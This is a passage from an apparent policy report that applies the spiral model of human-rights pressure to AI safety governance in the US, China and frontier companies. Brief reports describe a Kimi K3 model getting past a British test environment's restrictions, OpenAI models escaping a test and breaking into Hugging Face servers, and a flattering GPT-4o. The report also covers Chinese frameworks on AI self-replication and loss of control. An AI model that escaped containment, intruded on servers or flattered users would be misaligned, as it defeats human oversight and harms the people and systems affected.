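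In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", although other delegations had repeatedly raised it (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). Bush's officials had agreed that torture was wrong and argued about what counted as torture, whereas Kratsios disputed whether there was a serious danger to regulate.

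Kratsios (2026) made a fuller case in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He feared that the world would leave AI unused, as he believed it had left nuclear power for decades. The point about competition has some force for small companies, which can least afford lawyers and compliance staff, but much less for frontier developers, because the cost of training already keeps almost everyone else out.

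Kratsios said in the same speech that "we totally reject global governance of AI," and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, expected the US not to endorse the summit's declaration. But the US and China both endorsed it, along with dozens of other countries and international organizations (Fortune (2026)).

This may have happened because the declaration was nonbinding and the summits had moved towards the American position. That explanation is simpler than a government giving way to avoid standing alone. The summits' theme had changed from safety in 2023 to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Kratsios welcomed the change, though he suspected it was mostly cosmetic. In the spiral model, persistent critics change the government they criticize, but some of the change at the AI summits was the critics moving towards the government.

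The administration is open to some cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that it was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided how to proceed (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). Later that month he unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he told the group's members that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction.

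Shame depends on wanting to belong to the group that disapproves, so Pax Silica matters for social vulnerability. Through it, the administration has helped build a group in which a country earns respect by adopting AI quickly. A UN rebuke means little to officials who care more about their standing in that group than in the UN.

### The race with China

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. This argument is a counter-discourse that works much like the defence of harsh interrogation. An official who uses it can agree that safety is valuable and still say that losing to an enemy would be worse. Critics then have to prove that they aren't helping the enemy.

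The argument about competition with China is also harder to rebut than the claim that torture saved lives. Critics could check the torture claim against the CIA's own records, and in 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee did so and rejected it. No records can show what China would do if American developers slowed down, and the rivalry is real.

But the argument justifies less than its supporters want. It is a reason to avoid long delays that China would not match, though a poor reason to skip a few weeks of testing or keep quiet about accidents, and it supports protecting model weights from theft. It also depends on the winner being able to control what it built, because an American company's lead would be little help if its system escaped human control.

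China has also made the argument more awkward by sounding cooperative. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the Chinese government does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. American officials have some grounds for suspicion. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Nextgov, says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That is a good reason to bargain hard over inspections and the wording of an agreement. The plan aimed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, but CSIS observes that the administration has tried to shrink their role instead of leading them.

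To test whether the administration has a negotiating position, one can ask its officials what restraint by China, and what means of verifying it, would be enough for the US to accept limits of its own. An official who can't answer is probably using China to end the discussion.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

California and New York have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers, but Congress has not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and protects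 certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and the final version does not include the ban.

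These laws have changed conduct, but only modestly. Most leading developers had already published frameworks, so California mainly turned a voluntary practice into a duty. Its requirement to report incidents is more of a change, because it gives officials information that a company might otherwise keep to itself. Critics can also now cite a legal duty when they accuse a company of breaking its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied, and the dispute was over how to read an ambiguous sentence in the framework. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, so campaigners cannot take such a case to court themselves.

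In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In March, the White House (2026) went back to Congress with a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It proposed that states keep their general powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety but lose the power to regulate AI development, partly because development affects foreign policy and national security. The framework would also bar states from penalizing a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. The White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

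A single national standard is a reasonable goal, since a developer would struggle to follow fifty conflicting laws, but the framework would remove the states' rules on frontier development without replacing them with comparable federal rules. It also fits badly with the administration's message abroad. A month earlier, Kratsios had told an audience in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local". He was defending national governments against international bodies, but California could make a similar argument against Washington.

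### Bills without votes

In September 2026 Congress seemed close to acting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. That could be a good trade for safety, because neither California's nor New York's frontier law lets the state stop a release. It would be a bad trade if negotiators kept the override but dropped the power to block models.

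Other senators wanted to move faster. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). John Kennedy, another Republican, tried and failed to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

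Under unanimous consent, a bill passes without a recorded vote unless at least one senator objects. The failures of Kennedy and Warner are therefore weak evidence of how many senators would support a binding law, but they do show that its supporters could not get past a determined opponent this way.

The bipartisan talks were no more successful. By 29 September it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same day, six companies signed the White House accord, which relies on them to police themselves. Executives may have signed partly because they feared a law, and if so, the bills had some effect without passing. But none of these bills created a legal duty for developers to submit new models for government review.

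### Courts without a statute

In the torture case, the Supreme Court could apply the Geneva Conventions because the US had ratified them. American judges have no comparable federal law to apply to frontier AI. Judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic in August protected the company from government retaliation but imposed no safety duty on anyone.

Ordinary liability law has done somewhat more. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The next month, OpenAI introduced parental controls. The lawsuit may not have been decisive, since the company was already under pressure from the press and regulators, but OpenAI changed its product rather than just issuing a statement. Courts are well suited to such cases because there is a victim and a record of what happened, but they are much less useful against a developer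 that has taken a reckless risk that has not yet caused harm.

### What voters want

Public opinion is clearer on AI than it was on torture. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

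About eight in ten poll respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The race argument therefore seems to persuade the administration more than the public. But respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll cannot show how much of a lead over China they would give up for more safety.

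Voters have no obvious way to turn these views into policy. Just 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A party that expects to win few votes on AI has little reason to fight its donors or its president over it. The poll didn't ask whether people would change their vote because of AI. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. These campaigns can affect where companies build and who pays for the electricity, but moving a data centre to another county doesn't require a developer to test its models any better.

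### How the United States rates

The US rates mid-level on regime type for frontier AI. Democracy has allowed two large states to pass binding laws against the president's wishes, and it lets employees, parents and campaigners challenge powerful companies in public. The federal institutions that eventually restrained the CIA have done much less about AI, because Congress has not given the courts a safety law to apply. The torture case also shows that correction can be slow. Almost seven years passed between Bush's decision on the Geneva Conventions and Obama's order, and a dangerous AI model could cause harm long before a similar correction.

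The United States has low social vulnerability to foreign criticism. Over three years of summits and UN debates, it has signed texts that require almost nothing, and the current administration sometimes seems to enjoy being the one that objects. Criticism from governments it wants as partners, such as the members of Pax Silica, might be harder to dismiss. Vulnerability to domestic criticism is closer to mid-level because officials need votes, but it will stay hard to exploit while neither party expects to lose an election over AI safety.

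## Does China's concern for its reputation open it to pressure?

The current US administration dismisses most foreign criticism of its AI policy, but China's government has used diplomacy for decades to prevent criticism of its human rights record, which suggests that it cares what others think. Katrin Kinzelbach's *Resisting the power of human rights* (2013), the China chapter of the second book on the spiral model, found that China is materially strong but cares about its standing, and uses its strength to protect that standing.

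### Human rights after Tiananmen

Kinzelbach compares how the United States and the European Union pressed China after its army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Both imposed sanctions, and that August a UN sub-commission adopted a critical resolution. China's cabinet responded in November 1991 with a white paper on human rights. In *China's White Paper on Human Rights*, Kinzelbach places it in the context of the severe damage to the country's reputation. The white paper accepted human rights as a legitimate subject, but it gave priority to the right to subsistence and treated other rights as largely a matter of national sovereignty. Chinese officials have used this counterargument ever since.

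The US at first relied on trade. In 1993 Bill Clinton made China's normal trade terms conditional on progress on human rights. He dropped the condition a year later, after American companies had lobbied against it and China had not made the progress he wanted. The US also sponsored resolutions criticizing China at the UN Commission on Human Rights, usually with European support. None passed, though the 1995 attempt failed by one vote.

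Kinzelbach (2013) reports that China put pressure on other members of the commission to get those results. In 1997 France, Germany, Italy and Spain declined to back the resolution, so Denmark sponsored it, and China warned the Danes that their trade would suffer. The next year the EU gave up on the resolution and relied instead on a confidential human rights dialogue. This suited the Chinese government, whose officials could now hear the criticism in private.

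China did make some concessions. In September 1993 it freed Wei Jingsheng, its best-known dissident, nine days before the International Olympic Committee voted on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Games. Beijing lost by two votes, and police detained Wei again the following April. In 1998 China signed the UN covenant on civil and political rights, but Kinzelbach notes that it had not ratified the covenant fifteen years later.

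Chileans had used Pinochet's concessions to organize, but Chinese citizens had little chance to do the same. In 2009 a court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison for his part in a manifesto for democracy. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, China froze political relations with Norway, although the Norwegian government does not choose the winner. Norway restored relations in 2016 by promising not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. China had stopped Liu from applying pressure at home and made other governments more hesitant to apply it from abroad. According to *China's Human Rights Lawyers*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, the Chinese state still persecutes human rights lawyers, and only a tiny number of people actively resist.

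China has since become harder to press. GMF's *Embedding Human Rights in European and US China Policy*, a report from an American think tank, argues that China's vulnerability to outside pressure has declined while its power to coerce others has grown. In October 2022, for example, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. China's lobbying against the debate shows that it cared about its reputation, but its critics gained little from that concern because China won the vote.

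### What would AI safety cost the party?

The willingness grid gives autocracies a low score because they usually lose power by complying with human rights norms, but that reason does not apply to much of AI safety. Independent courts, a free press and competitive elections could end the Communist Party's rule, while requiring developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons could not. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the party as much as anyone else, and the party has an extra reason to fear one because it tolerates no rival centres of power.

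The Chinese Communist Party would still lose something under some AI safety norms, such as those that let outside auditors publish their findings, legally protect employees who take their warnings to the press, or let foreign inspectors visit Chinese data centres. It would lose even more from a ban on mass surveillance with AI. Xi Jinping has said that AI should "always remain under human control", but he may well mean control by party officials.

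China may therefore accept the aim of preventing a catastrophe but reject the openness that would let others check whether it had done so.

### Rules on content and rules on catastrophic risk

China adopted binding rules on generative AI in 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. A company whose service could influence public opinion must register its algorithm and undergo a security assessment.

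A technical document from February 2024 explains how to test a model. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Eight of the 31 risks concern socialist values and prohibited content, and most of the rest concern discrimination, business misconduct and violations of personal rights such as privacy. None of the 31 concerns building a biological weapon or a model escaping human control.

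The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to control what people read, but a dangerous model could cause harm before release, for example by escaping a test environment. The rules show that the state can make AI companies change their products, but not that it has used this power against catastrophic risks.

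Chinese policy on those risks is newer and mostly less strict. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a safety framework released under the guidance of the internet regulator in September 2024. According to the framework, future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

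In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times also reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that China has not proposed the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic advocates.

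According to GCSP, China's cybersecurity standards committee has created a separate tier for advanced systems, set at around 10^26 computing operations. That is close to California's threshold. China had also written nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026 (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026)), but the rules for the few most capable models could still be weak.

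A comprehensive law could close the gap. In July 2026 China's planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law reflecting "Chinese characteristics", the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang also wanted developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and offered companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under lighter rules (Phoenix's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026)). The next day, Caixin's *China to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

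The text of the law will be better evidence than the announcement. The law would be a serious safety measure if it covered models that companies use only internally and let a regulator stop their development. If it mainly extended the existing registration and content rules, it would add little protection against catastrophe.

| Measure | Content and political control | Catastrophic risk | Status |
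|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Main purpose | Barely covered | Binding |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Covered | Loss of control included | Guidance |
| Guidelines on AI agents, 2026 | Covered in part | "Operational loss of control" included | Regulators' guidelines |
| Comprehensive AI law | Likely | Unknown | In preparation |

### A warning in the party's journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance*. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

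Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports this reading but cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay also doesn't call for slowing down.

The rest of Qing Yuan's argument is more familiar. It blames "individual countries" for unilateral export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. It also contrasts the Western emphasis on individual rights with developing countries' concern for a fair chance to develop, which closely resembles the argument of the 1991 white paper. A reader could believe the warning about survival is sincere and still expect Chinese diplomats to use the other passages against anyone who asks for inspections.

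The recommendations, which Qiushi's website republished on 27 November, are also much milder than the warning. They include safety red lines, which the essay does not define, and human control over AI at all times. They also suggest that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is sensible diplomacy between rivals, but these subjects are an odd starting point if models are already slipping out of control.

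The essay is good evidence that people close to the leadership are allowed to discuss extinction openly. An official or scientist who wants stricter rules can now quote the party's own journal, which is safer than quoting a foreign critic.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and make the models more transparent. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these did not include a promise to halt a model.

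The most detailed Chinese framework comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. GCSP notes that the framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red, but most reached yellow for persuasion and manipulation. Publishing results for rivals' models is useful, but the laboratory cannot make their developers follow its framework.

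Pressure from other scientists has also had some effect. When DeepSeek submitted a paper on its R1 model to the journal *Nature*, the reviewers asked for more information, and the version published in September 2025 included details about safety. The reviewers had no legal power over DeepSeek, but they could withhold publication in one of the most prestigious journals in science, which its researchers wanted.

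Commercial ambitions work against such pressure. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although experts want red lines on recursive self-improvement. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a British government test environment. Chinese developers face the same temptations as American ones and disclose less about how they handle them.

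### Seeking credit abroad

Chinese officials also want recognition for making AI safer. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Wang Ruomeng told reporters in November that a Chinese model had helped with an international security incident, apparently this one, and called for shared safety standards and joint reporting of vulnerabilities (Sina Finance (2026)).

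Soon after the break-in, Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?*, a commentary on Qiushi's website, called the incident proof that the US paid too little attention to safety, and criticized the EU for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation. This comparison gives the Chinese government a reason to look responsible, and critics can cite it whenever a Chinese model misbehaves. But the government does not have to do very much to look responsible next to a careless rival.

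China also seeks standing through its proposals for global AI governance. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and the World AI Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai in 2026. The initiative stresses respect for sovereignty, and Qiushi's website defends each country's right to choose how it regulates AI. China also offers computing power and training to developing countries. They have good reason to accept, since 87% of large models are in a few rich countries, according to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan.

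As the host, China would be embarrassed if members complained that its developers were hiding accidents. But members that depend on Chinese computing power may keep quiet, as China's trading partners did at the UN. The government could also cite the sovereignty principle in response to any complaint.

### The gene-edited babies

An earlier scandal shows how China has responded when its scientific reputation was at stake. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. The news broke just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, whose organizers called the work irresponsible. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned it in an open letter and warned that it would damage the reputation of Chinese science. The website of the *People's Daily*, the party's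 newspaper, had praised the experiment as a breakthrough but soon deleted the article.

Within days the science ministry ordered He to stop. In January 2019 provincial investigators concluded that he had forged an ethics review and evaded supervision in pursuit of personal fame. That December, after a closed trial, a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

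China then changed its rules. Guidelines from 2003 had already prohibited such experiments but set no meaningful penalty. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The government also created a national committee on science ethics. Its 2023 rules on ethics reviews require an extra expert review for some AI research as well, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health.

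This sequence fits the idea that Beijing responds to scientific reputation, but there was also pressure within China. Chinese scientists were just as angry as foreign critics, and the party had its own reasons to punish a researcher who deceived the authorities. Compliance was also easy because the researcher had few powerful defenders and no important Chinese industry depended on editing embryos.

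China's government was far less cooperative when it might itself have been to blame. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. The next month China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because of dumping. It used its material strength to protect its standing, as it had against Denmark and Norway.

An accident at a Chinese AI company would fall between the two cases. The government could blame the company, as it blamed He, and size alone would not protect the firm. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. But punishing a leading AI developer could weaken China in its competition with the US. If the accident happened in a military or security project, China's response to Australia is probably the better guide.

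### Who can press from inside?

A Chinese campaign group that publicly accused a leading developer of breaking its promises, as the Midas Project did in the US, would risk trouble with the state. Scientists have more room to speak because the government needs their advice. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined foreign researchers in Beijing in calling for red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or seek power. Six months later, the regulator's first safety framework described the same dangers. Other people were discussing them too, so Yao's group may not have influenced the framework, but this channel resembles the boomerang, with experts in place of dissidents.

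Think tanks offer another route. In the first issue of Fudan University's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (June 2026), Li Yan, of a Beijing institute linked to the security ministry, called for scientifically defined risk thresholds and red lines. Li also recommended flexible, inclusive governance and small steps towards larger agreements. The *Qiushi* essay made similar recommendations five months later. Li may have influenced it, or both authors may have followed the same official line.

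State media allow some debate. China Daily's interview *Superintelligence development* urged caution because a superintelligence might be malevolent. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) is a *Legal Daily* interview with two legal scholars about the planned law. The quality of the debate is uneven. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the comments of several prominent scientists as broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, and suggests that the scientists have not had to defend their views against strong criticism.

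These insiders can persuade officials to write a rule, but they are poorly placed to expose a breach. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after he died of Covid-19 and the public reacted with fury. An engineer who notices a dangerous model would have reason to fear similar treatment. A legal duty to report incidents won't help much if local officials or managers punish the people who report them.

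### How China rates

China rates mid-level on regime type for rules against catastrophic risks. The party has its own reasons to want AI under control and has shown it can impose rules on companies, but it has not yet turned its warnings about loss of control into binding rules for frontier developers. China rates low for norms that require independent scrutiny or restrict state surveillance, as it would for civil rights.

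China's social vulnerability is also moderate. It cares more about its standing than the current US administration does, but it can retaliate against governments that criticize it. Foreign scientists and the developing countries China hopes to lead are more likely to influence it than Western governments are, especially when they can criticize a company or a researcher without accusing the Communist Party.

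## Are AI companies easier to move than their governments?

A critic with no influence over the US or Chinese government can sometimes get a developer to change a product within days. The 1999 spiral model could not explain this because it treated governments as the target of pressure. The revised model also covers pressure aimed directly at companies, and two chapters of the 2013 book examine the results of such campaigns.

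### Shell in Nigeria

Deitelhoff and Wolf (2013), in *Business and human rights*, describe a change of role in which companies that violated human rights norms commit to them and sometimes go on to promote them. Shell's conduct in Nigeria is the best-known example.

In the early 1990s Shell ran a joint venture with Nigeria's state oil company that pumped nearly half the country's oil. The Ogoni, a people of the Niger Delta, organized against the pollution and demanded a share of the revenue. In November 1995 the military government hanged their most prominent leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, and eight others after an unfair trial. Shell had said that a company must not interfere with a state's legal process, and it asked for clemency only after the men were sentenced.

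The executions set off an international campaign against Shell. Risse and Börzel write that consumer boycotts over Nigeria cost Shell serious revenue, and that they worked because consumers cared about human rights. But the effect of Nigeria is hard to isolate, because German drivers had already boycotted Shell in June 1995 over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Shell had dropped that plan within weeks, and its managers knew how easily drivers could switch to another petrol station.

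In 1997 Shell added support for human rights to its business principles. In 2000 it joined other companies, campaign groups and the American and British governments in drawing up rules for how oil and mining companies should use security forces. By then it was promoting norms as well as accepting them. It had a commercial reason to do so, since a company that pays for better conduct wants its competitors to pay for it too. Deitelhoff and Wolf also see a larger role for companies where governments cannot or will not provide public goods.

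Shell had a famous brand, customers who could easily switch to a competitor, and a headquarters that could write rules for its subsidiaries, but the subsidiaries did not reliably follow those rules. In 2011 the UN Environment Programme found severe oil contamination in Ogoniland and reported that Shell's Nigerian company had not followed its own clean-up procedures.

Shell also opposed rules that others might have enforced. Corporate lobby groups campaigned against the binding norms for business that a UN sub-commission proposed in 2003, and the norms never took effect. Rampton notes that Shell joined the opposition while presenting itself as a leader in corporate responsibility.

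### The Global Compact

*Encouraging greater compliance* (Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz 2013) studies a gentler approach, the UN Global Compact. Launched in 2000, the Compact asks companies to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive, and nobody inspects its conduct. It must publish regular progress reports, and the UN has expelled thousands of companies for failing to do so. A company that reports on time is much less likely to be expelled, even if it behaves badly.

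The chapter focuses on the Compact's local networks, where companies in the same country meet and learn from one another. The networks combine peer pressure with capacity-building. Frontier developers have a similar body in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum is small enough for each member to see whether the others are taking part, but because the members are competitors, they are not well placed to punish one another.

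### Customers

The closest AI equivalent to the Shell boycott followed OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department, signed in February 2026 after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. Many people deleted ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Within days OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans but kept the contract. Users could switch to a competitor as easily as Shell's customers could, and this competitor had refused the department's terms.

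But customers do not always want more caution. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that critics considered too flattering, and brought it back about a day later for paying subscribers because they missed it. The subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 treated a slowdown itself as an injury.

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which are less likely to leave in anger because they have built their own software around its models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a company that builds a system on someone else's model formally report the model's developer for breaking the EU's rules, though the company may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

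### Staff

Few people can train a frontier model, so employees ought to have more influence than customers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. The employees had enough power to defeat the board, though they used it to restore a chief executive the board no longer trusted.

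Staff pressure also worked in May 2024. Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticize it. After current and former staff protested, the company dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises. The change required little of OpenAI and made later warnings possible.

The warnings of 2026 were about the pace of development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing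 of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that all three dispute this. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI is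 right, other employees may now hesitate to contact an evaluator, which the three researchers said they feared.

These departures brought publicity, but both companies released new flagship models in November. Employees who resign also lose their influence inside the company. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If they all did, the companies might find it harder to recruit, but nobody inside would be looking for the problems those employees used to report.

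Employees who stay can go to a regulator. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a confidential EU channel through which developers' employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can report anonymously. An engineer in San Francisco can use it too, although European protection against retaliation may be little help against a Californian employer.

### Investors

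Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, then recovered to about 45% above it by 4 December.

Investors' most direct influence is likely to favour growth. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). With those commitments, Anthropic would find it expensive to hold back a finished model for six months. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a public purpose against profit but does not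 require them to choose safety in any particular case.

Shareholders in a listed company can also sue under securities law if the company says it follows safety procedures and the share price collapses when they learn that it doesn't. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors over their oversight of safety after the 737 MAX crashes. Under the 2021 settlement, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with safety experience. The crashes had already killed 346 people, so the case is a better example of shareholders punishing a safety failure than of preventing one.

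Shareholder votes have had less effect. In December 2023, a proposal at Microsoft for a report on AI and misinformation received about a fifth of the votes. The founders of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, hold a majority of the votes at their companies and can defeat any such proposal.

### Courts and insurers

Courts have made developers pay, mostly for harm to identifiable people. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the files. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement penalized the piracy without restricting the training.

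American state officials had more influence on frontier safety through corporate law. OpenAI began as a charity and needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure smoothly. In May 2025 it gave up a plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In October the two officials let a revised plan proceed after OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt a release. The officials succeeded because OpenAI needed their cooperation, and they have no similar leverage over a developer that was always a business.

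Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that skips its tests, much as fire insurers reward buildings with sprinklers. In late 2025 several American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, instead sought permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. An insurer that excludes a risk loses its chance to set conditions for covering it. The largest developers can also carry a good deal of risk without insurance.

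### Regulators abroad

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs on X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Within days X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Later that month the European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the EU's law on online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that since 2 December the AI Act has also banned systems that generate such images.

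Chinese developers can be harder to reach. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked DeepSeek's app, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

### What the EU AI Act requires

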